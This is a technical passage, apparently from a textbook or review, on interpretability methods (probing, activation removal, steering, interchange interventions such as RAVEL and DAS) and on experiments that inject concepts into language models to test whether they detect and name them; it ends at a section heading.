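Researchers test whether a model uses a probed direction by changing the activation along that direction and observing the output. They can remove the activation's component along the direction, add to it (steering), or replace it with the component from a run on another input (an interchange intervention). The table shows the small network's output for x = 2 under each intervention. Without any intervention, the output is 2. The interchange copies the component from a run with x = 5.

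| Direction | Can a probe read x from it? | Remove it | Add 1 | Interchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h₂ | no | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| h₃ | yes | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Here removal and interchange both identify h₃, while addition also has an effect along h₂, which contains no information about x. In a real network nobody knows the role of each direction in advance, and all three interventions can give misleading results.

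### Removing a direction

If a model uses a property, it should perform worse without it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT. To remove the component of an activation h along a direction w of length 1, they compute

h′ = h − (w·h) w.

Afterwards w·h′ is 0 for every activation, so a probe along w can no longer tell them apart. Other directions may still predict the property, so Elazar and colleagues use iterative null-space projection. They train a linear probe, remove the directions it uses, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. (A probe's null space is the set of activations to which it gives a score of zero.)

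*Amnesic Probing* removed each of six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time, because the word was visible in the input. The control for each property removed the same number of directions, chosen at random.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
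|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information didn't hurt the model's word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

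Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the other four properties. The evidence is weak for grammatical relations, because BERT's activations are only 768 numbers long. Removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind, and random removal did nearly as much damage. The evidence is better for the 12 parts of speech, where removing the probed directions did 28 points more damage than random removal. When the test hid the word, BERT also began to replace words such as "and" and "of" with words such as "rotate" and "say", as expected if the removal had erased information about the part of speech.

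Removal also takes away anything that accompanies the label. In the earlier example where every text about bread was in capitals, the probe would learn a mixture of topic and capitalization, and removing that mixture would disturb both. Elazar and colleagues check for this by attaching the correct label to the stripped activation and retraining the output layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 parts of speech, so the label was enough to make up for the damage. It reached only 74% for grammatical relations, where the removal had destroyed other information too.

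A property can also look unused when it isn't. Iterative null-space projection removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The result also depends on the task. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered word-prediction accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. The harmless removal in the table therefore shows only that BERT's last layer doesn't need this information to repeat a word that is visible in the input.

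### Adding a direction

Steering shows that the rest of the network responds to a direction, but not that the network uses that direction in ordinary processing. In the small network, for example, adding to h₂ also changes the output. Researchers also use steering to test whether models can report injected concepts.

A large enough push in almost any direction may have some effect, so steering experiments need a comparison with random directions of the same length. Martorell and Bianchi ran this control on two small Llama models in their experiments, described earlier, on steering models' ratings of their own states. Steering along the probe's direction changed the rating more than any of the 20 random directions did in only 4 of 8 combinations of model and state.

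The strength α is also hard to interpret. Aparin and Gaintseva point out that adding the same vector changes the length of activations and turns some further than others, depending on their original length and direction. To separate the two effects, they fixed the angle between the steered activation and the concept vector and varied only the length. Length had little effect on the behaviour they were steering, such as the sentiment of the text. But when steering was strong, making the activations 20% longer than normal reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by a factor of up to 1.8. So some of a steered model's loss of fluency can come from the length of its activations rather than from the concept.

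Even when steering has a strong effect and the text stays fluent, it may change more than the state the direction is named for. Martorell and Bianchi had another model compare pairs of responses steered in opposite directions and pick the one that better expressed, say, happiness. Its accuracy ranged from 63% to 97%, with a median of 82%. But the judge compared responses only on the steered state, so this test could not show whether the happier response also sounded more interested or less focused.

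### RAVEL: cause and isolate

An interchange intervention avoids the choice of strength, because the new value comes from a real run of the model. It can also cover a subspace, which is a set of several directions and all their combinations. If the rows of a matrix W are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, the new activation is

h′ = h + WᵀW (h_source − h).

This replaces the part of h inside the subspace with the corresponding part of h_source, and leaves everything else as it was.

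*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses interchange interventions to test whether a subspace carries one attribute or several. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each city, it lists the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

To test a subspace thought to encode a city's country, researchers run the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a sentence about Tokyo and save the activation at the last token of the city's name. They then run the model on a prompt that asks which country Paris is in, and replace the subspace's values at the last token of "Paris" with those from the Tokyo run. The answer should change from France to Japan. If the prompt instead asks what language people in Paris speak, the same replacement should leave the answer as French.

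The cause score is the share of country prompts on which the answer changes to the source city's country. The isolate score is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer stays correct for the original city, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is the average of the two.

Suppose a researcher tests three subspaces on 100 prompts for each attribute, using pairs of cities that differ in every attribute. Suppose also that subspace A contains most of what identifies a city, B contains mainly the country, and C has no effect on the model.

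| Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country changes | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| Language stays | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| Continent stays | 20 | 65 | 100 |
| Time zone stays | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Latitude stays | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Longitude stays | 5 | 90 | 100 |
| **Cause** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| **Isolate** | 0.12 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **Overall** | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

For A, the isolate score is (10 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 5) / 500 = 0.12. Someone who measured only the cause score would choose A as the best country subspace, although it mostly turns Paris into Tokyo. The overall score doesn't help much either, since A and C have almost the same overall score despite having opposite faults.

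### The 2024 results

Huang and colleagues compared seven ways of finding a subspace or set of features.

- Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. A classifier then selects the ones that predict the attribute.
- A sparse autoencoder re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features out of 16,384. A classifier again selects among them.
- An adversarial probe looks for the subspace whose removal makes the attribute hardest for a linear classifier to predict.
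- Differential binary masking selects individual numbers in the activation to swap.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the subspace on the interchange itself, rewarding it when the model gives the source's answer.
- Multi-task versions of masking and DAS also reward leaving the other attributes alone.

The table gives percentages for familiar cities (or other entities) in new prompts. The last column shows the overall score averaged across all five entity types.

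| Method | Country: cause | Country: isolate | Overall, all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 52.5 | 31.4 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 75.4 | 29.3 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 84.7 | 22.4 | 50.9 |
| Masking | 66.0 | 37.9 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 89.3 | 17.7 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task masking | 67.6 | 50.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | 70.7 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

Much like subspace A, DAS and the adversarial probe usually change the country attribute, but they usually change the other attributes too. Multi-task DAS scores 19 points lower than DAS on cause and 53 points higher on isolate.

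High probe accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On activations from an earlier layer, linear classifiers identified the country of familiar cities with 100% accuracy, but they could have done this by recognising each city. Their accuracy on new cities was 78%.

The overall scores look less impressive compared with doing nothing. The model answers about 95% of the benchmark's prompts correctly, so leaving it alone would give an isolate score of about 95, a cause score near zero and an overall score of about 48. Principal component analysis scores below that, as does swapping the whole activation, which scored 39.5.

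Some attributes are harder to separate than others. For language, multi-task DAS had an isolate score of 90.3 but a cause score of 20.0, so it preserved the other attributes mainly by having little effect. Huang and colleagues found country and language difficult to separate with all five methods that learn from labels or interchanges. Even a perfectly specific country subspace would change both if later layers infer a city's language from its country, so this difficulty need not mean that the subspaces were coarse.

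The isolate score also covers only the attributes in the benchmark. Intervening on a subspace that doesn't change a city's language or time zone might still change its currency or climate, and multi-task DAS has no training signal to prevent that.

Later work has raised more doubts about the cause score. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, is meant to set stable standards for comparing methods that locate mechanisms in a network and methods that find features in its activations. Like RAVEL, it scores most of its tasks by how often an interchange produces the expected answer, but a subspace can produce that answer in a way the network normally doesn't.

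### Pathways the network does not normally use

The small network from the start of this section shows how. Take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂. An interchange along h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect. But an interchange along v, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 2, changes the activation from (2, 0, 2) to (3.5, 1.5, 2). The output becomes 2 × 1.5 + 2 = 5, the same as an interchange along h₃ would produce.

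The mixture works because h₁ differs between the two runs and h₂ can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant, and describe the result as an interpretability illusion. Removing v doesn't expose the illusion, because it gives (1, −1, 2) and the output falls to 0, just as it does when h₃ is removed.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and the correct answer is "Mary". Earlier work by Wang and colleagues reported that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this signal to choose the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal in layer 8's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token position separately. Wang and colleagues had found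 no significant contribution from this MLP.

An interchange is scored by how much it reduces the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means no preference is left. Swapping the MLP's whole activation slightly increased that preference, for a score of −8%, but swapping one learned direction scored 46.7%. The MLP compresses the activation's 3,072 numbers to 768 before passing them on, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, the score fell to 13.5%. For a direction learned in the residual stream, a similar removal only lowered the score from 140.7% to 127.5%, which suggests that the model uses most of that direction.

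Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations meet this definition of an illusion. The test could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, but credit the examples with advancing the field.

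Makelov and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, which is that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" in the small network depend on the choice of axes. If v and u = (1, −1, 0)/√2 replace h₁ and h₂ as axes, v contributes x to the output and u contributes −x, so both directions are in use but their effects cancel. They consider it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a network would contain such a pair.

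### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a comparison that doesn't depend on this choice. They swap the whole activation at the same place and use the effect of that swap as the reference, since it involves no training and transfers only what the network computed. In the small network, swapping h₁ and h₂ together leaves the output at 2, so the network passes nothing on through them. Swapping along v alone changes the output by +3, and along u alone by −3.

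Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of swapping orthogonal parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. Such a part need not isolate the concept any better, but training that rewards larger effects will favour it.

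Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with swapping the whole state at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and region of text in six small models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In a RAVEL task about the languages of cities, intervening on a direction learned in the last state before a Llama model's output changed the answer more than replacing the entire input did, for all 100 test pairs.

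Most of the excess came from the training target. When DAS was trained with a squared-error loss to match the effect of replacing the entire input, its effect was usually larger than the whole swap's, but it came close to the whole swap's effect when trained to match that instead. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect where whole swaps showed no significant one. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

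The comparison shows how far a learned effect exceeds anything the network produces at that place, but it doesn't settle whether to call a direction dormant or one of a cancelling pair. The excess can also raise a cause score. At 8,800 of the 16,489 places, DAS produced the expected answer significantly more often than the whole swap did (medians of 33% and 16%). Tanyel and Ayvaz did not recalculate RAVEL's published scores, so the size of the effect on those scores is unknown.

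This check can't replace the isolate score. A whole swap passes it by definition, yet it replaces everything the activation contains about a city.

### A specific effect does not make a specific probe

Steering tests the effects of changing an activation, while a probe's score depends on what produced the activation. Steering along a direction can therefore have a specific effect even if a probe using that direction responds to more than one internal state.

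Suppose, in the earlier two-number example, that later layers use the first number (bread) to determine whether the model mentions bread, and that nothing uses the second (ocean). Adding (1, 1) then makes the model mention bread and has no other effect, so the steering looks specific to bread. But the output of the probe with weights (1, 1) still rises equally with either number, so it doesn't distinguish bread from ocean.

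A good RAVEL result has the same limitation. A country subspace might include a direction that differs between languages but has no effect on the model's answers. Swapping it would not change those answers, so the isolate score would stay high, but a probe that read the subspace could still respond to language.

A weak result can also be ambiguous. Martorell and Bianchi found that ratings of one state often followed the probe for another, which could result from overlap between the probes or from the process that produces the ratings. They attribute it mainly to the rating process, because the probes' directions were only partly similar (the median absolute cosine was 0.26) and this similarity explained little of the pattern.

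To find out what else a probe responds to, a researcher has to produce other states and record its score. For a linear probe with weights w, adding a concept vector v at strength α changes the score at the same layer by exactly

α (w·v).

Steering along a probe's own direction always raises the probe's score, whatever that direction represents, so the informative test is to steer with the vectors of other concepts. With Hollowell's nearly parallel emotion vectors, for example, adding "scared" would raise the "afraid" probe's score almost as much as adding "afraid" would, if the two vectors had the same length and were added at the same strength.

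## Experiments that plant a known concept

When an experimenter injects a known concept into a model and the model reports on its own state, the experimenter can grade separately whether the model detected anything and whether it named the right concept.

### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey ran this test on Claude models as a short scripted conversation.

1. The experimenter tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. The script supplies the model's reply, "Ok."
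2. The experimenter asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. On injection trials, he adds a concept vector at one layer, starting just before this question and continuing until the model finishes its answer.
4. Another Claude model grades the answer.

The concepts were 50 randomly selected words, including "bread", "volcanoes" and "secrecy". To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. An answer failed if it mentioned the word before claiming to detect a thought, because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text.

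Claude Opus 4.1 both detected and identified the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. It and Opus 4 performed best of the models tested. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, so 20% corresponds to about ten successes. Without an injection, the production Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence.

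An injection might make the model more inclined to say yes in general. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. The injection might also make the model more inclined to talk about bread, and saying "yes, I detect a thought" might be the easiest way to bring it up. In another version of the prompt, the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still claimed to detect a thought in 18% of 50 trials.

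Random vectors were harder to detect. They had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, whereas the main experiment used strength 2. Even at that length, the model detected only 9 out of 100. The words it gave for random vectors and for reversed concept vectors, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model confabulated these words, although the detection may be genuine.

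### How steering can supply the name

A model that detects only that something is present could still name the concept correctly. The injected concept vector stays in the activations while the model writes, and it usually makes the model talk about the concept. Once the model has written "Yes, the thought is about", the vector makes the correct word more likely to come next.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising one token's score by Δ, with the others unchanged, multiplies its odds by e^Δ:

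p′ / (1 − p′) = e^Δ × p / (1 − p)

Suppose "bread" would normally have a probability of 1 in 10,000 at this point, and the injection raises its score by 8. This multiplies the odds of "bread" by e⁸, or about 2,981, so the model would name bread on about 23% of these trials without having recognised anything.

Lindsey accepts that once a model has noticed an injection, it is not surprising that it goes on to talk about the concept, since steered models typically do. He considers the noticing to be the interesting part, because the model has to compute whether its internal state fits the context.

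The objection also shows a limit of the definition of content-specific access. The model's answer as a whole meets the definition, because a different vector of the same strength makes the model give a different name. But a steered model asked to say any word could meet it in the same way. The name shows that the concept influenced the output, but not whether the signal behind the "yes" carried any information about the concept.

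### What models guess when they are wrong

If naming comes from steering and detection comes from a separate signal that carries no content, a model's wrong guesses should reflect its default words, not the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested this on two large open models, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. They used 821 concepts, made up of Lindsey's 50 words and 771 other common nouns. They varied the injection layer and strength, running 61,575 trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama. A small Claude model graded detection and identification separately, and the rates exclude garbled and off-topic answers.

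| Model | Detection, worst to best layer | Correct name, worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.6% (layer 80) to 53.9% (layer 30) | 1.3% (layer 80) to 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Llama | 4.3% (layer 70) to 31.7% (layer 30) | 0.7% (layer 80) to 12.9% (layer 30) |

Llama's peaks are both at layer 30, where about two in five detections came with the right name. That share can't be calculated from Qwen's two peaks because they are at different layers. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-positive rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

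Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". The next most common was "dog", at 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but cannot reliably identify it.

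It is unclear why the models guess "apple" so often when they are wrong. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", so it may be the model's standard example of a word. But Llama gives it only 0.01% for the same request and still guesses it more often than any other wrong concept. With the full injection prompt and no injection, Qwen's probability for "apple" never exceeded 0.014% at any layer, so the prompt alone doesn't produce the guess.

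The grading limits what we can conclude from the wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald told the grader to accept any guess close in meaning to the injected concept, such as "cold" for snow, and to mark only clearly unrelated concepts as wrong. The wrong guesses therefore exclude near misses, which partly guarantees that they won't resemble the injected concepts. The low rate of correct names is better evidence, because it counts near misses as correct and still doesn't exceed 13.9% at any layer.

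### Changing one ability without the other

Lederman and Mahowald then looked for changes to the experiment that affect naming more than detection. In the priming experiment, they replaced the scripted "Ok." with the concept's name, so the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. The models still never reported an injection when there was none.

With an injection, the hint increased correct naming more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gain was 17.7 points in naming, from 6.1% to 23.8%, and 11.4 points in detection, from 22.7% to 34.1%. Llama's largest gains were 9.3 points in naming and 7.8 in detection. This shows that a model can base its answer to "what is the thought about?" on an odd word in the transcript. It is weaker evidence about where the name comes from when there is no such word, and a model with some real access to the content might also benefit from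 a hint.

In another experiment, run only on Qwen, the injection stopped at the end of the user's question, so the model wrote its answer without it. Detection hardly changed. The model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layers 50 to 90, as expected if steering during the answer supplies the name. At layers 20 to 40, however, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often the concept appeared. Steering during the answer can't be the source of the name at these layers, although attention may still carry the effect of the earlier injection forward and make the word more likely.

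The last experiment measured how many words Qwen wrote before naming a concept. "Apple" and other wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct names came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model defaults to "apple" early in the answer unless the steering is strong enough to push it towards the injected concept. It is hard to see why correct names would take longer than wrong ones if the model identified the concept when it detected the injection.

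They also had a grader read 2,915 answers word by word, and it usually judged that detection was settled before identification. This is weaker evidence, because detection also comes first in the question.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that detection and naming depend partly on different processes. But the detection signal may still contain information about the concept. In Lindsey's tests, some vectors were much easier to detect than others, and those for abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest.

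### Asking about another model

The detection rates may overstate what the models notice. In one control, Lederman and Mahowald showed a model a transcript of the injection test and asked whether the model in the transcript had received an injected thought. They injected the vector into the activations of the model that was answering. It had no evidence about the model in the transcript, so it had no reason to say yes.

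At many layers, both models answered yes as often when asked about the other model as when asked about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald therefore doubt that the reports at these layers are genuine, and limited their timing experiment to layers and strengths where the two rates clearly differed.

Even under those conditions, Qwen accepted some strange claims. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, it said on 29% of trials that it could feel hands, and agreed on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It answered yes to the real question more often than it accepted any of these claims, which is the main reason to think that more than a tendency to agree is involved.

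An earlier version of the paper treated the difference between first-person and third-person answers as evidence that the models have direct access to their own states. Lederman and Mahowald withdrew this claim after a further test. The third-person prompt was much longer because it contained a transcript, and when they added an equally long transcript to the first-person question, detection was also low. With a short third-person prompt, Qwen said yes about the other model far more often, though in many cases still less often than about itself. So part of the apparent first-person advantage came from prompt length.

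### Choosing from a list

The best evidence that some content survives is the 1.05 bits that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured with nine concepts. Steering is a poor explanation for their result, because the vector was removed before the model was asked the question, and the model answered with a number from a shuffled list. An injection that makes the word "love" more likely doesn't make the number 4 more likely, unless the model first matches the concept to its place in the list.

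Averaged over 16 prompts, a random vector raised the probability of a yes by only 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors of the same length. Detection in this model therefore doesn't respond to just any disturbance.

Fano's inequality converts the 1.05 bits into a limit on how often anyone could name the concept from this reading. For n equally likely concepts, let C be the concept, R the reading, and e the share of trials on which a guess based on R is wrong. Then

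H(C | R) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(n − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The second term is the most uncertainty that can remain about the true concept if the guess is wrong, since n − 1 others are left.

With nine concepts, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The reading removes 1.05, which leaves 2.12. The inequality therefore requires

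h(e) + 3e ≥ 2.12,

and the smallest e that satisfies it is about 0.39. No rule for turning the reading into a name can be right more than about 61% of the time. The same calculation gives a ceiling for the other prompts.

| Case | Mutual information | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 bits | 11% |
| Least informative of the 24 prompts | 0.52 bits | 45% |
| Prompt that explains how introspection could work | 1.05 bits | 61% |
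| Most informative prompt | 1.66 bits | 76% |
| Complete information | 3.17 bits | 100% |

A reader reaches the ceiling only if its errors are spread evenly over the other eight concepts. The errors here were uneven, and accuracy was only about 30%. So although 1.05 bits is well above zero, most injections remain unidentified, even with only nine options.

Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of steering may simply persist, and this applies even when the model chooses its answer from a list. Injecting "love" could leave a trace that makes the matching entry stand out, and the model could give that entry's number without recognising that anyone had injected the concept.

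Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede that such a trace, combined with a signal that something is unusual, could explain both their detection and identification results. The model's yes-or-no answers also worked about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights, which suggests that the model couldn't tell what kind of change they had made.

The two experiments also differ in difficulty. A faint trace of the concept may be enough to choose among nine listed options, but in open naming the concept has to compete with every other word the model could produce, including "apple". The 1.05 bits were also measured at a late layer, not in the model's final answer. A model can therefore have some access to content in a forced choice while its open guesses are mostly confabulated.

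### Comparing naming with ordinary steering

A direct way to test the steering explanation is to inject the same vector and ask for a word without mentioning injected thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran this test on six models that accept both images and text. Each model saw a plain grey image and filled in fields for the main object in the image, whether it detected an injected thought, and one word for the thought. The comparison prompt asked for the main object and the first word that came to mind.

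The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was the only model that did better when asked about injected thoughts. The experimenters injected each of 150 concepts while the model was producing its answer. The model claimed detection on 44.7% of trials, and on 34.7% it named the concept correctly without also listing it as visible. It falsely claimed detection on three of 972 trials without an injection.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues summarise the comparison as 35% against 3%, but these figures use different scoring rules. The table compares like with like.

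| Scoring rule | Asked about injected thoughts | Asked for the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Exact word | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Language model as judge | 33.3% | 5.3% |
| Closest of the 150 concepts in meaning | 34.7% | 15.3% |

The last rule is so lenient that it counts "loyalty" as a match for "dog". Human judgments matched the other two rules much better, and both of those show a difference of 28 points. The finding therefore holds, and it contradicts the simplest version of the objection, that the injection makes the model say the word at about the same rate regardless of the question.

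A more careful version of the objection still holds. Equal steering could produce very different naming rates if the two prompts differ in how likely the concept's name is before injection, or in how strongly they favour other words. In the earlier calculation, raising the score by 8 increased a probability of 1 in 10,000 to 23%, but the same increase would raise a probability of 1 in a million to only 0.3%. "The first word that comes to mind" may also have a stock answer that is hard to displace. A better comparison would give both prompts the same final field and similar probabilities for the concept names before any injection.

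Results from the other five models show how misleading a detection rate can be. The table gives detection rates for concept vectors and random vectors, then exact naming rates under each prompt.

| Model | Detects concept vector | Detects random vector | Names concept, asked about thoughts | Names concept, asked for first word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 0.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
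| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | not measured |

Qwen3-VL-8B detects more injections than Gemma but names the concept on only 3.3% of trials, less often than it does when asked for any word. It would rank first on a test that recorded only detection. It reports concept vectors over six times as often as random vectors of the same relative strength, so it isn't just responding to disturbance in general. It seems to respond to something that concept vectors share and random ones lack, which would be partial access, covering a state's general type but not its content.

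### The right concept, wrongly explained

Gemma's success depends heavily on the prompt. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues told the model in the prompt that an injected thought is separate from the image. Without that instruction, correct naming fell from 34.7% to 10.0%, and the model listed the concept as a visible object on 65% of trials. Correct naming fell to zero when the question about the injected thought came before the one about the image. It was also zero with a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, and the model then listed the concept as visible on 52% of trials.

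An unrelated object in the picture also interfered, lowering detection from 44.7% to 15.3% and correct naming from 34.7% to 2.7%. These failures are the opposite of Qwen3-VL-8B's, because the model often has the right concept but doesn't report an injection.

The contrast was sharpest when the experimenters injected vectors at the positions where the language model reads the image. When they injected a vector for an object, computed from pictures of it, Gemma listed the object as visible on 46.7% of trials and never reported an injection. With a random vector at the same layer, Gemma reported an injection on 46.0% of trials but listed no injected object. The random vector was four times as strong, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the model can treat a meaningful disturbance as part of the picture and is more likely to report a meaningless one as an injection.

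The same kind of vector put an absent object into 87% of captions of real photographs during ordinary captioning, when the prompt didn't mention injected thoughts. The captions named the specific object and described it as part of the picture. A test of identification therefore needs to record the source given in the output for the concept, as well as whether the word is right.

### Does improving detection improve naming?

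Training a model to detect injections does not necessarily teach it to identify them. If the training rewards only a correct yes or no, the model can answer perfectly by detecting only that something was injected, as can a probe trained on yes-or-no labels. Training a model to locate an injection does not necessarily teach it to identify the injection either. Rubin and colleagues' probe could locate random vectors, which have no content, almost as well as concept vectors.

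Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning improved detection and localisation, but neither improvement is evidence that the models got better at naming the concept. A direct test would train a model only on yes-or-no detection, then measure how well it names concepts absent from the training data, with the first-word prompt as a comparison.

Training after the initial text-prediction stage matters for the joint task. Lindsey scored models by subtracting their false-positive rate from their rate of correct identification, and no model without this later training scored above zero. These models often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there, so part of the improvement with later training may come from fewer false alarms rather than better naming.

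An intervention by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They found a direction in Gemma's activations that distinguishes injection trials where the model leans towards "yes" from those where it leans towards "no". They then added this direction in trials with concepts they had not used to find it, under three prompts.

The model had previously reported nothing on the form that began with the question about the injected thought. Adding the direction raised detection to 80% and correct naming to 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues infer that the concept had been available all along but the model had failed to report it. With the standard prompt, the direction mainly produced false alarms, on 83% of trials without an injection, and the model named thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness". With the prompt adapted from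 Lindsey's, yes answers rose to 39%, but correct naming reached only 2.7%, and the model still listed the concept as visible on about half of the trials.

Making a model say yes more often can improve naming, but only under some prompts. Even in the case where naming improved, steering could explain the result. The concept vector was still present while the model wrote, so it could have supplied the name once the added direction had produced a "yes".

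## What a report of detection rests on

A model that answers "yes" after an injection and "no" without one seems to detect a change in its own activations, even if it can't name the concept, but an injection can also produce a "yes" in other ways. It might push the model towards "yes" on any question, make all its answers less certain, or change its text so much that any reader of the transcript could tell something was wrong. A low false-positive rate can't exclude these explanations, because none of them applies without an injection.

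### A general shift towards yes

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. With the best of 24 combinations of layer, strength and type of vector, the model detected and named the injected concept on 20% of trials, about as often as Claude Opus 4.1 had. The average over all conditions was 3.3%. When the model had to pick the concept from a list of ten, its best score was 18.2%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

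The model's best result at judging injection strength, 70% against 25% for guessing, is weak evidence that it can tell one strength from another. After being told that it had received an injection, the model had to classify the strength as weak, moderate, strong or very strong. All the trials behind the 70% used a strength of 9, and 5 to 10 counts as moderate, so a model that always answered "moderate" would have scored 100%. Over all strengths and settings, accuracy was 18.3%, although this figure counts garbled answers as errors.

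In a revision from March 2026, Hahami and colleagues tested the yes-or-no answers more strictly. They measured how far an injection moved the difference

ΔL = score("YES") − score("NO"),

where the scores are the ones that the model converts into probabilities. They then repeated the injections while asking factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether the Earth is flat. The shifts on the two kinds of question were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.999), and Hahami and colleagues conclude that a general shift can fully explain the model's apparent success. A correlation ignores size, so this conclusion also requires the two shifts to be about equally large.

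Lindsey's similar control on Claude had found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online essay with experiments on 14 open models, points out that counting answers can miss such a shift. Suppose an injection raises ΔL by 4 on both of these questions:

| Question | ΔL before | ΔL after | Probability of yes before | Probability of yes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
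| Did you detect an injected thought? | −3 | 1 | 5% | 73% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −12 | −8 | 0.0006% | 0.03% |

A push toward "yes" that changed only the answers the model was less certain about would make it start reporting injected thoughts, but it would still almost never say that the Earth is flat. Lindsey's control therefore rules out a push strong enough to overturn confident factual answers, but not this weaker one.

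### Choosing a sentence

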